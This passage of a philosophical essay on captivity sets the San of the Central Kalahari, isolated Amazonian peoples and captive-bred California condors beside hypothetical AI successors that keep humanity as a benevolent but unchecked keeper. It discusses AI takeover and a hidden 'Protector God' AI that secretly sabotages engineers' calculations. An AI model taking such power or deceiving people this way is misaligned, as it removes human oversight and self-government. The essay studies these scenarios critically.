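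The plan is not yet secure. A government committee has proposed four phases of consultation and legal reform between 2026 and 2029, but many legal questions remain open. Chebanne warns that a new government could reverse the policy after the 2029 election unless parliament first writes it into law. He thinks full implementation could take 50 years and cost several times the national budget. The conservationist Joseph Mbaiwa worries that Basarwa whom the state allegedly removed from the Moremi Game Reserve could demand the same treatment. That would be a practical difficulty for the government, but if their claims are equally good, it is hardly a reason to reject either group's.

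San communities disagree among themselves too. The committee found that some people in Molapo and Gugamma, two settlements inside the reserve, would actively oppose an unrestricted return by those who had moved out. Residents of Metsiamanong said they had no right to live or gather food in the territories of neighbouring settlements. In New Xade, a resettlement village of about 1,614 people outside the reserve, many want to go back, but a substantial number would prefer recognition of their land rights without having to move. Pheage's *CKGR Basarwa Resist Return of Others* describes these findings as resistance to Boko's plan. We should also expect such disagreements among people who govern themselves, since every political community has to decide who belongs to it and who may use which land.

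On the five points, the reserve always offered plenty of space, and its managers did not plan who had children. Residents could leave, but their main complaint was that they could not come back, a problem that the usual picture of captivity leaves out. A keeper that controls a boundary can keep people out of their home as well as confine them to it. The reserve was as large in 2002 as in 1961, but by 2002 the government had decided that it was for animals.

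### Peoples who refuse contact

Some Indigenous peoples, mostly in the Amazon, avoid nearly all contact with outsiders. Estimates of their number from 2015 and 2016 vary widely. ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* puts it at around 50 societies in South America, while Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* gives more than 100 worldwide. An estimate credited to FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs department, is 50 to 100 in Brazil alone. None of these figures is a census, because nobody can survey these peoples directly.

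For decades Brazil sent expeditions to contact isolated peoples, and disease and violence destroyed many of the peoples they reached. In the late 1980s FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, changed its policy to protecting isolated peoples' land and leaving them alone. Peru has a similar policy on paper.

The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill challenged this approach in *Protecting isolated tribes*, a 2015 editorial in *Science*. They argued that isolation was not working, because loggers, miners and others kept meeting these peoples by accident and bringing diseases. They also doubted that such small populations could survive in the long term, and Walker told VICE News that people were "going extinct". They concluded that governments should plan contact carefully and provide food and round-the-clock medical care for a sustained period.

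Survival International (2015) replied that Walker and Hill's examples of well-designed contact had left many people dead. Eighteen FUNAI experts also rejected the proposal in an open letter, as Jo Griffin reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. In *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, the Forest Peoples Programme agrees that many isolated peoples will probably not survive unless governments protect them far better. But it argues that they have decided, for their own reasons, to avoid contact with the rest of the world, and that only they may change that decision. A group of Peruvian Indigenous federations called the proposal arrogant and said the people behind it thought they should have the final say on how others live.

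The argument about long-term survival is similar to the one zoos use for managing small populations. It could be correct about a group of thirty people, and they would want to know that before choosing a course, but it wouldn't justify outsiders choosing for them. Outsiders can't tell them about it without making contact. A government that stays away also leaves them without vaccines they may never have heard of, so it is not simply obeying their wishes.

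Leaving isolated peoples alone is still the better default. They know that outsiders exist and can approach them, and some have done so. If they later ask for help, doctors can be ready nearby, as the Forest Peoples Programme recommends, but nobody can undo an expedition that forces contact and brings influenza. Walker has himself used satellite images to study 29 isolated settlements, measuring gardens and counting huts, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Protecting the World's Last Isolated Communities From Above*. The inhabitants have not agreed to this either, but it is much less dangerous than a visit and may help governments keep intruders away.

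People who are left alone are still not sovereign if the state can decide what happens to their land. In Peru's Kugapakori, Nahua and Nanti reserve, the government opened about a third of the protected area to gas extraction. Three wells were already operating when it approved another 21 in January 2014, the Forest Peoples Programme reports. People living there might make every decision about their own village and never learn that officials in Lima had approved drilling a few kilometres away.

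### If AI successors left people the Earth

A reserve for people might be very large. In one imagined case, AI successors leave humanity the whole Earth and never enter it, but people may not go beyond the upper atmosphere. People keep their countries, elections and disputes. They have as many children as they like, and no AI decides who marries whom.

At first, almost nobody would lose anything they now use. Only a few hundred people have ever been to space, and twelve have walked on the Moon. In living space, reproduction and daily rules, the arrangement looks much more like a self-governing territory than a zoo. But nobody could leave, and only the AI successors could change the boundary. The restriction would also matter more over time, since it would close off whatever future humanity might have had elsewhere.

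Setting land aside can mean opposite things for people, as the 2026 scenario *AI 2040* shows. The scenario, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, "Historic & Nature Preserves" cover 99 per cent of the world by 2036 and include Paris and New York as well as Yosemite. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a response to the scenario, asks whether these preserves would be kept away from people or shared with them. Yosemite would still be a park if nobody lived there, but Paris would become a museum.

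An AI that respected the Earth's border could still do great harm from outside it. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, for example, it might dim the light that every harvest depends on. Donaldson and Kymlicka discuss this kind of problem for wild animals. They think sovereignty requires outsiders to stop pollution and other damage from crossing the border, and to compensate for harm they have caused. People who could not leave the Earth would need at least as much from the AI successors.

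Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that we have no right to spread over the entire globe, because others already live in the wild places. The AI successors might use a similar argument to keep us off Mars if they had settled it. The argument would be weak for an empty planet around another star, where we would displace nobody. Donaldson and Kymlicka also want human beings to recognise the limit and restrain themselves, which is different from having a more powerful neighbour impose it.

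Someone could object that everybody already lives within borders. A farmer in Bolivia can't move to Norway just because she would like to, yet we don't call Bolivia a reserve. If a border were enough to make people captives, nearly everyone would be a captive, and the word wouldn't distinguish people kept by AI from people today.

The usual reply is that citizens can contest their borders by voting for a government that will open them, arguing in court or campaigning for a treaty. This is true of a country's own border policy, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the Bolivian farmer has no vote in Norway and may never persuade Norwegians to admit her. However, her government can negotiate with Norway, and she can try many other countries, since Norway doesn't control everything outside Bolivia. In the imagined case, one power controls every route out and has no need to bargain.

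The residents of the Central Kalahari were far weaker than their government, but judges could rule against the government and voters could replace it. People confined to the Earth could object only through channels that the AI successors chose to give them and could later close.

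## A kind keeper with unchecked power

Suppose the AI successors never closed those channels, listened to every complaint, respected the Earth's border and treated people well for as long as anyone could remember. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that people in this position would still be unfree, because everything they enjoyed would depend on the goodwill of something they could not control. He thought even the friendliest superintelligence would make people its pets, the outcome Minsky considered lucky.

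Some people like the idea of being kept by AI. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that we want to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of us all the time. Luck (2024) quotes him in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, and compares the choice of whether to build superintelligence to boarding a plane. Most of us accept a small risk of a crash because the flight will normally go well. If the best we could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, we would stay at home whatever the odds. So if life as a pet is the best that superintelligence could bring, it matters a great deal whether that life would be bad.

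### Freedom as non-domination

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an old idea of freedom from the republican tradition in political thought. Pettit thinks people are not free if they live under domination, which means that someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not that power is used. Many people would call themselves free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. But a master may let his slave come and go, and a rider may leave the reins loose so that her horse can wander, and the slave and the horse still do as they like only because someone else allows it.

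Under Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it has (1) a capacity to interfere, (2) on an arbitrary basis, (3) in choices the other is in a position to make. A master who never gives an order still meets the first condition, because he has the power to give one. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to respect the other's interests as she understands them. The third condition allows domination to be partial, since an employer might have this power over a woman's working hours but not over her religion.

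Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". Simpson illustrates the idea with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only a day after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice, but on his terms, so she does not dominate him. If she kept the key longer because she thought it would do him good, she would dominate him. An AI could likewise do a great deal for people without dominating them, as long as it acted on instructions they could withdraw.

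Governments often interfere with people, through taxes and criminal law. Pettit thinks they can do so without dominating anyone if citizens can effectively contest their decisions by voting, going to court, protesting and, as a last resort, rebelling. But if citizens had influence only for as long as the government chose to allow it, the government would still dominate them.

Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, add that the reason must come from the other person's power to interfere, so someone can feel nervous in front of a famous singer without failing the test.

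### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow's argument has five steps.

1. Someone who is subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices is not free.
2. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in almost any choice that people made.
3. People could neither control it nor overthrow it.
4. If it was kind it might never interfere, but it would still be able to.
5. So people would be unfree, however kind it was.

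AI successors have final power over people by definition, so in their case nobody can dispute the second and third steps. Sparrow thinks that having an AI ask people what they want and listen to their answers would help only if people could also stop it when its reasons failed to convince them.

He also expects people to fail the eyeball test. Cats and dogs work to please their owners, and people would have a strong incentive to please the AI in case it turned against them. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, describes the same effect in slavery. A slave will usually do what he expects his master to want, so the master controls him without interfering. People kept by an AI might stop asking for certain things long before the AI refused any of them, and it could then truthfully report that it had granted every request.

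Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he insists that we should regard the prospect as a threat, not a promise. He doesn't specify the circumstances. The concession means that he treats the loss of freedom as a very serious harm, but not one that outweighs everything else.

### An AI that acts only in people's interests

For Pettit, it matters who decides what is good for people. This is a reply to the argument that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary if it interfered only for their good. A paternalist acts on his own view of your interests and dismisses yours as inferior, and Pettit counts this as a clear case of domination. The AI's view might well be better than yours, as might that of the friend who keeps the key to the drinks cabinet, but acting on it while dismissing yours would still be domination.

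Luck accepts that a friendly AI would dominate people but asks whether the same argument would also apply to God. The philosopher Richard Swinburne describes God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and reasons that such a being must also be perfectly good. People could not overthrow this God or meet God as an equal, so God would dominate them even without ever intervening in the world. Anyone convinced by Sparrow's argument should therefore want God not to exist. Luck expects believers, and unbelievers who would like there to be a God, to reject this conclusion, and thinks they must then reject one of Sparrow's premises.

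A republican could reply, in line with Sparrow's concession, that God would dominate us but that God's existence might still be good overall, since freedom is not the only thing worth having. Comparing an AI to God also makes the AI look safer than it is, because Swinburne deduces God's goodness from God's other qualities, whereas an AI would be good only if its makers had succeeded in making it so.

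Luck also describes two possible futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity become rich, decadent and frightened, and people decide to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In the first, the AI cannot act against people's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, although the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", which means having as much freedom as possible while still allowing interference for the right reasons. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

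The example shows that it can be good for something to overrule all of humanity. But it supports only a power to stop people from attacking others, while Sparrow's superintelligence could also decide where people lived and whom they married. The example also leaves out the aliens' role. A court that answered to both humans and aliens could have stopped the attack just as well, without anyone holding unchecked power.

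Luck's other example is the family. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because removing every chance of misusing their power would also remove the intimacy and care that children need. She thinks parents should keep this domination to a minimum. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to suggest that adults resemble children. But an AI successor could keep its power indefinitely, with nobody able to step in, whereas parents lose theirs as their children grow up, and relatives, teachers and courts can step in before then.

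### An AI that could never want to do harm

Engineers might try to build an AI that would never want to act against people. Sparrow replies that people would still depend on what the AI wanted as long as it could harm them if it chose to. They would remain free only if the AI were unable to act against them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether something with such limited desires would count as an agent.

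Luck has a good answer to the doubt about agency. Most of us could not form a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun, and we are no less agents for that. Pettit's theory may also be less strict on this point than Sparrow suggests. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts that an internal barrier can remove domination if it disables someone in the way a phobia does. A man whose terror of heights keeps him off ladders lacks the power to climb through his neighbours' upstairs windows. A moral conviction that burglary is wrong is different, because he could act against it or give it up. So if an AI's aversion to harming people worked like a phobia, Pettit might have to say that the AI did not dominate them in that respect.

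Another of Sparrow's worries is harder to answer. An AI with fixed desires would also have a fixed idea of what was good for people, while people's own idea might change. If its designers gave it an unalterable aversion to letting anyone damage their health, it could stop people two centuries later from living at the bottom of the sea or fasting for religious reasons. Those people would be bound by the rule, just as later generations on the starship would be bound by the founders' limit of 450 if they could not change it.

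The designers could avoid this by making the AI unable to act against what people decided after careful thought. But then people would control it, and it would not be a keeper. Pettit wrote that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of republic he recommended. Luck acknowledges that Pettit may have meant only that such a republic is hard for human beings to sustain.

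### Whether any crowd could dominate anyone

A different objection is that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet, with or without AI. Simpson imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. Any two of them together are strong enough to interfere with him, but none can do so alone. The slave does as he likes only because they jointly allow it, so Pettit should say that they dominate him.

But everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position. Simpson's example is a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in India's caste system, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, mobs lynched Dalits for this. Suppose everyone in his village has sincerely given up caste prejudice. They could still attack him together, and only their moral convictions stop them. Pettit holds that other people's convictions are not enough to make anyone free, so on his view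 the Dalit is unfree, as is anyone whose neighbours could combine against them.

Pettit can't reply that an unorganised crowd has no real power, because he relies on the people's power to resist their government. Simpson compares the crowd to bathers on a beach who could rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain. They have the power to rescue her before they link arms, although none of them could do it alone.

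The philosopher Niko Kolodny has suggested a test that republicans might use to avoid the problem. We imagine one agent trying to interfere while everyone else's wishes stay fixed, and ask whether the attempt would succeed. None of the three benevolent masters would succeed, so by this test none of them dominates the slave. Simpson objects that the test misses any power that people can only use together. Kolodny doesn't endorse the republican view himself. He thinks the wrong between master and slave is subordination, the fact that one ranks below the other, and Simpson is sympathetic to that view.

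Lovett and Pettit answer that a group can interfere only if its members are already in a position to act together. The members must know that they share the wish to interfere, and they must have a plan that they all recognise. For example, any two local residents could overpower a woman who jogs through a park each evening. They do not dominate her, because two residents who wanted to do so would probably not know about each other, and asking around would be risky. Lovett and Pettit contrast this with a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, where the white customers dominated a Black customer even when nobody spoke, because each knew that the others would back anyone who told him to leave.

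This account is convincing for crowds, but it is not reassuring about AI. A single superintelligence would resemble a lone master because it would have nobody to coordinate with. Many AI systems in constant communication could meet both conditions far more easily than strangers in a park.

Simpson concludes that freedom has to be compatible with relying on other people's virtue, and that people with enough self-restraint do not threaten anyone's freedom. If he is right, a sufficiently virtuous AI would seem not to threaten it either. But a villager relies on hundreds of neighbours, who can hold back one of their number if he turns violent, while a kept population would rely on the character of a single keeper, with nobody to restrain it.

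### How likely interference is

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think we can explain what is wrong with having a master without the idea of domination. In Simpson's summary, critics like them say that what matters is how likely others are to interfere with us over time. A kind master may lose his temper or his money, so even his slave faces a serious risk of interference. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but lives alone, gathering food and meditating. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that they are any less free.

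We can put the disagreement as a simple product:

chance of interference = chance that the powerful party wants to interfere × chance that it succeeds if it does

Carter and Kramer care about the overall probability of interference, which is the chance that the powerful party wants to interfere multiplied by the chance that it would succeed if it tried. Lovett and Pettit say that republicans care about probability too, but want protection to be as strong as possible whatever the powerful party wants, which means making the second chance small. Suppose a burglar has a 1 per cent chance of wanting to enter a house and a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the locks, while an AI has a 1 in a million chance of wanting to enter and would certainly succeed. The chance of a break-in is one in a million in both cases, but on the republican view only the AI's power takes away the owner's freedom.

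She is not obviously less free today in any way that affects her life. Simpson thinks the dispute is partly about words, because some people hear "she will not interfere, but she could" as a complaint and others hear "she could interfere, but she will not" as reassurance.

Someone who cares only about probability still has good reason to want checks on an AI successor. Its power might last for centuries, and small risks add up. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against people each year, independently of earlier years, the chance of it doing so within 700 years would be about a half. People would also find it very hard to know the yearly risk, because they would have to take the AI's intentions largely on trust.

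### A ruler nobody notices

Tegmark's hidden Protector God, an AI which in Conn's summary maximises human happiness, avoids much of what makes domination unpleasant. Most people would not believe it existed, so hardly anyone would flatter it, though a few who suspected the truth might pray to it. People would plan their lives and argue with their governments much as we do.

By Pettit's definition, the Protector God would dominate its subjects completely. It could interfere in any choice they made, and they could not contest decisions they didn't know anyone had made. They would appear to pass the eyeball test because they would feel no fear or deference. But Lovett and Pettit explain that the test shows whether someone has enough protection against a power we already know about. They compare it to measles, where the disappearance of spots shows that a child has recovered only if she had measles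 in the first place. The Protector God's subjects are unafraid because their ruler has hidden from them, even though nothing protects them from it.

The deception could also do its own harm. If a city voted to dam a river and the AI knew the dam would burst, it might plant an error in the engineers' calculations to stop the project without revealing itself. The city would be safer, but the engineers would blame themselves, voters would lose confidence in them, and residents would be misled about how well they can run their own affairs.

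Van Belle ranked the Protector God above the Benevolent Dictator. A republican might well reverse the order. The dictator interferes more openly and perhaps more often, but its subjects know whom to ask for reasons and can organise to demand change, even if they cannot force it.

### Contented captives

Other captives know that they have a keeper and do not mind. Their contentment may be an adaptive preference, one formed by getting used to few options. The social theorist Jon Elster's example was Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's change of mind is poor evidence of whether he would have enjoyed them. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those people form by deliberately training themselves to want what they can have, which may be sensible.

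The economist Amartya Sen used similar cases to argue against measuring how well people live by how satisfied they are. Someone who has been poor all her life may learn to expect little and take pleasure in small mercies, and a survey of her satisfaction would then miss much of her poverty. Nussbaum met badly malnourished women in southern India who had apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to question it. She prefers to ask what people are able to do and be. People whose families had lived under an AI for generations might likewise say they had everything they wanted, even if nobody had designed them to be content.

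Pettit builds on Isaiah Berlin's point that if being free meant only that nothing frustrated your desires, a prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to leave. The prisoner might be happier, but he would still be locked in. Pettit adds that if being free meant only that nobody actually interfered with you, a slave could free himself by charming his master. In a passage Simpson quotes, Pettit says you can't become free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet".

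Other philosophers worry that outsiders can use the idea of adaptive preferences as an excuse to ignore what people say. Donald Bruckner points out that everyone adjusts their aims to what is possible, often wisely. A woman who is not good enough to become a professional violinist may take up teaching and come to love it, and it would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't really want to teach. Bruckner thinks a preference can still count, however it began, if the person endorses it after thinking it over.

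Serene Khader argues that development workers are too quick to assume that poor women who accept bad treatment cannot think for themselves, when many are choosing the best of their bad options. She reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing and would probably change in better conditions. Even then, she wants outsiders and the people concerned to work out together what to do.

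Suppose a rival AI offered to free a contented kept population, and they refused. The rival should leave them where they are, because removing them by force would mean acting on its own view of their good, as Sparrow's friendly AI might. But their refusal would not show that they were free, because their contentment is weak evidence that anyone could have stopped the keeper from making their lives worse.

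It would be better to give people kept by AI a real alternative, with honest information about life elsewhere and a right to come back if they disliked it. Some might want the right to leave without wanting to use it, like the San in New Xade who want rights to their land but don't want to move back.

### Whether anything could make up for lost autonomy

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) goes further than Sparrow and claims that losing autonomy is a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate". Like Sparrow, Krook imagines an AI that acts in people's best interests. Its decisions are so good that it becomes irrational for people to choose for themselves. They must either insist on choosing and do worse, or obey and live as something like slaves.

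One of his examples is a self-driving car. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. A car built to prevent harm might refuse to take you to your best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. Even if the roads were dangerous, you would have had no say in whether the party was worth the risk.

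Krook defends his claim with the case of the happy slave. Slaveholders in the American South said that their slaves were happy, and visitors from the North remarked on the slaves' singing. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy. Douglass showed that the visitors had misunderstood the singing, but not that no captive could be happy. Krook allows that a captive may experience a form of happiness but says it is not real or true happiness, which comes close to making his conclusion true by definition. He could instead say, as Pettit does, that slavery would be wrong even if the slaves were happy.

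Krook also compares life under such an AI to a conservatorship, in which a court gives someone control over the affairs of a person it thinks cannot manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Krook says her father gained control over her finances, her work and her daily schedule, although she was still touring the world. In 2021 she told a judge, "I just want my life back".

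Spears's conservatorship shows how bad it can feel to have someone else run your life. It is less useful as an example of a keeper that serves people's interests, since Spears did not think the arrangement served hers. She could also appeal to a judge who had authority over her conservator, and the arrangement ended that year, whereas a population under an AI's conservatorship would have no such judge.

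The claim that no reward could compensate for losing autonomy is too strong. People give up some autonomy for ordinary reasons when they join an army or agree to an anaesthetic. Krook presumably has a total and permanent loss in mind, but a mother might accept even that to save her child's life, and few of us would call her irrational. Sparrow's view that the benefits would have to be extraordinary is more plausible. It allows for the mother's choice but rules out trading everyone's freedom for minor benefits such as better films and shorter queues.

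Krook's argument about lost skills is more useful. People who leave their decisions to an AI may become worse at making them, and so have more reason to keep relying on the AI. He cites a study of 319 office workers and other professionals who used AI at work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. These were self-reports, and thinking less about a task is not the same as losing the ability to do it. But if Krook is right about the long run, a keeper that offered people their autonomy back after a century might find that few of them could use it.

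### Arrangements that might reduce domination

If Pettit is right, a keeper's promise is not enough, because the keeper can break it. People would need protection that does not depend on the keeper's goodwill. Domination comes in degrees, so partial protection would still be worth having.

Constitutional rights could help protect people, though no court could force the AI successors to obey them. Even a human government was able to change the law that the San relied on when they sued it. A constitution might forbid the AI successors to alter people's children, enter their homes or move the border of their territory. If these rules were public, everyone would know when the AI had broken a rule, and an AI that cared about its record might hesitate before breaking one.

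The protection might also come from machines with no will of their own. Simpson suggests in passing that machines may one day protect people without intending to, which people cannot do. A lock, for example, keeps out burglars without dominating the person inside. Engineers could try to build such limits into the hardware that AI systems run on, but this would work only if a system much cleverer than the engineers could not get around them.

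A right of exit would allow people to leave for somewhere the keeper did not control. This assumes such a place exists and that people could survive there without the keeper's help. It also assumes the keeper would mind losing them. An employer treats workers better when they can easily resign, because it needs them. A keeper that looked after people out of kindness, and gained nothing from them, would have no such reason to improve its treatment of those who stayed.

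People might also be safer if several powers checked one another. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for present-day AI, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. It also recommends that users and communities decide what an AI should help them achieve, and contrasts this "consented guidance" with a system whose makers set the goals for everyone. The proposal fits a world where people can still switch systems or do without one.

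Among AI successors, this arrangement would require the rivals to stay roughly equal and not join forces. If each knew that the others would back it against human beings, they would be in the position of the white customers in the café. Even if they stayed apart, people would depend on one of them for protection from the rest, much as the wild animals in Hooley's protectorates depend on human states. A small country can sometimes do well by playing great powers off against each other, but it usually has to stay on good terms with at least one of them.

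People could also try to keep some power. Lovett and Pettit think citizens can resist a government only if each protester can expect others to support her, and that either intimidation or indifference can destroy this expectation. A kind keeper could destroy it without intimidating anybody, by making people so comfortable that few would bother to protest.

AI systems that people still had the power to overrule would not be AI successors, because they would not have the final say. People would have the best chance of keeping that power while AI systems still needed them to build chips and run power stations. Sparrow would rather not rely on such arrangements. He thinks concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt any research that might lead to superintelligence.

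## Whether captivity is better than extinction

Someone could agree with Sparrow that people kept by an AI would be unfree and still prefer that to human extinction. Defenders of captive breeding make the same kind of choice for animals. Their best case is the argument from rescue, which has four steps.

1. Without captive breeding, the species will die out.
2. Captivity can keep it going.
3. Keepers will later be able to return it to the wild.
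4. Returning it is worth what the captive animals lose in the meantime.

A zoo could use this argument even if Jamieson is right about liberty, because the harm of captivity is supposed to be temporary. The first three steps are predictions, so events can confirm or refute them. People argued about every step in the case of the California condor before biologists caught the last wild bird in 1987.

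### The dispute over capture

Mills wrote in 1980, in *Last Chance for the California Condor?*, that the official estimate of the wild population was 25 but biologists were sure of only 13. The US Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Audubon Society planned to catch condors, fit them with radio transmitters and eventually keep five pairs for breeding. Mills supported the plan. Conservationists had already tried a refuge, extra food and limits on hunting and pesticides, but the birds kept declining. Zoos had bred the closely related Andean condor. The only California condor in captivity, a male at the Los Angeles Zoo called Topa-Topa, had spent two years courting trees, visitors and his keeper.

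On 30 June 1980 a two-month-old condor chick died while biologists were handling it, and California revoked the permits for trapping and handling condors. Critics saw the death as proof that the rescuers were a danger. Friends of the Earth proposed 24 other steps in press papers from January 1982, such as buying habitat, restricting guns and studying a poison that ranchers used on ground squirrels. The group thought more than 30 condors remained and that they were breeding better than officials had claimed.

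David Brower, who founded Friends of the Earth, wrote in those papers that condors "can survive and hold onto their freedom". A book review in High Country News says he would rather have seen the condor extinct than bred in captivity, but in 1982 he argued that nobody had to choose between the two. Carl Koford, who had studied the birds since the 1930s, warned that a cage-raised condor would be only "a partial replicate" of a wild one, because young condors learn from their elders for years. The zoologist Starker Leopold saw nothing to gain from returning pen-raised birds to "an unreceptive environment" unless people first understood and corrected the cause of the decline.

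Others did prefer extinction to captivity. Heneman's *The condor recovery debate, 30 years later* reprints a 1981 essay by the birder Rich Stallcup, who wanted people to protect the condors' remaining range and otherwise let them die with, as he told the birds, "the dignity that has always been yours". Mills called this kind of objection sentimental. He said condors were tame, sluggish birds, and told of a hiker who had photographed one eating the hiker's packed lunch.

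A tame bird can still lose a great deal in a cage, especially if it would otherwise fly 200 miles in a day. But Stallcup's appeal to dignity has a weakness, because it is hard to see how a dignified extinction would be good for any particular bird. Every condor dies whether or not the species survives, and the last one presumably doesn't know it is the last. A dignified extinction might, however, spare people from seeing condors in cages.

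The ornithologist Frank Pitelka raised a more practical objection, that the same millions of dollars would do more for other endangered species. This would be a reason to refuse even if all four steps of the argument were sound, since a rescue can succeed and still use money that could have saved others.

Mills had assured readers that nobody intended to remove the whole wild population, but in 1985, after several more condors had died, the government decided to remove it. The National Audubon Society, which had helped start the breeding programme, sued to keep the last birds in the wild and lost on appeal in 1986.

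### The condors since 1987

Condors bred well in captivity, and releases began in 1992. At the end of 2025 there were 607 condors, 392 of them in the wild, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status* (2026). By the summer of 2026 the total had fallen to 596, with 381 in the wild (BenitoLink, 2026).

| Year | Young that fledged in the wild | Captive birds released | Deaths in the wild |
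|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 | 27 | 58, including 21 from bird flu |
| 2024 | 20 | 56 | 43 |
| 2025 | 16 | 46 | 22 |

In each of these years, more condors died in the wild than fledged there. Lead is the main killer. A lead bullet breaks into fragments when it hits a deer or a pig, and condors swallow the fragments when they eat the remains. Condors feed in groups, so one carcass can endanger many of them. Utah Public Radio's *A single meal can put dozens of California condors at risk* (2026) describes a researcher who counted more than 40 at one dead sheep. By the end of 2025, lead had killed 161 wild condors, half of those with a known cause of death.

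Staff therefore put out lead-free carcasses and try to catch every bird twice a year for a blood test. The Peregrine Fund's *A Season of Growth for California Condors, and a Celebration to Come* (2026) reports that two of the four young condors hatched in Arizona and Utah in 2025 needed treatment for lead poisoning. The Yurok Tribe, which manages a newer flock in northern California, found in its spring checks that no bird needed treatment.

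Bakker, Doak and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral shifts mask the success of legislation and outreach*, analysed records of California's condors from 1996 to 2023. Without new releases, the population would have shrunk by 2.9 per cent a year, a rate that would halve it in about 24 years. Lead poisoning increased even though California's bans on lead ammunition reduced the danger. The condors had started to behave more like wild birds, as biologists usually hope released animals will, and this exposed them to more lead because they ranged more widely and ate fewer of the lead-free carcasses put out for them. People were probably also shooting more wild pigs.

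The condors also depend on their keepers' budgets. Federal money has covered about 30 per cent of the Peregrine Fund's condor work, and the group's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the money for core field operations will fall significantly from 2026. In 2025 another group, the Ventana Wildlife Society, began raising $410,000 to replace lost federal funds, and its director told KCBX that releases were at risk.

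### What the condor case settles

The breeders were very probably right that the condor would otherwise have died out. Today's flocks have blood tests, veterinary treatment and some protection from lead ammunition, yet those in California still could not sustain themselves without releases. The 22 birds left in 1982 had far less help. Friends of the Earth did not mention lead in any of its 24 steps, although the limits it proposed on guns might have unintentionally reduced lead poisoning a little. Mills doesn't mention lead among the causes of the decline either, but he expected radio transmitters to help biologists find sick and dead birds, which was a good reason to catch some.

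Leopold's warning also holds up well. Breeders returned condors to the wild before anybody had dealt with lead poisoning, the main cause of their deaths, and it continued to kill them. But he was wrong that there was nothing to gain. Breeding kept the species alive while researchers traced the lead to bullets and legislators acted. Bakker and colleagues also found that the flock in Baja California, Mexico, where lead poisoning is very rare, would grow by 1.7 per cent a year without releases. So captive-bred condors and their descendants can live without constant rescue if the place is safe enough, however much they have lost of the culture Koford wanted to save.

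Some of the original captives were later released, including the last wild condor to be caught, a male known as AC-9, who was freed in 2002. Other birds died during the effort to restore the species. The biologist Chris West told Jefferson Public Radio (2025) that only two were left of the 14 he had worked with in his first year, more than two decades earlier, and that lead had killed most of the others. Condors can live for 60 years, but one bird in his current flock died at 18 months, after three months outside. Both captivity and release can seriously harm an individual bird, and we can't tell from the number of condors alive today whether those harms were fair to the birds that suffered them.

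Heneman asks whether people are saving the condor or operating "a very large, free-range condor zoo". On IUCN's gradient, the flocks fall somewhere between captive and wild. They choose their own mates and routes, but most would probably dwindle if their keepers stopped work. The rescue was justified on the grounds that the condors would return to the wild, but after more than thirty years of releases they have only partly done so.

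### How often species return

*Extinct in the wild* (Smith, Abeli and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 animal and plant species that had survived only in human care at some time since 1950. Of these, 12 had wild populations again and 11 had died out altogether. Donal Smith, the lead author, told Mongabay (2023) that "failures are about as common as successes".

That is true of the species whose fate is settled, of which 52 per cent returned to the wild. But most of the 95 were still in human care, and only about 13 per cent of the full list had returned. Some of those still in care will return, so the final share will be higher, but the usual result so far has been continued captivity. The Socorro dove, for example, has spent about a century and 37 generations in captivity. A species also counts as returned once it has a wild population, even if that population needs as much help as the condors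 do.

Smith and colleagues found that nobody had ever tried to release 41 of the species. Some have no safe habitat to return to. Guam is still unsafe for the Guam kingfisher, so conservationists were considering releasing it on Palmyra Atoll, thousands of kilometres away. But delaying capture is also dangerous. Officials eventually agreed to take the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, into captivity, but they had waited too long and it became extinct.

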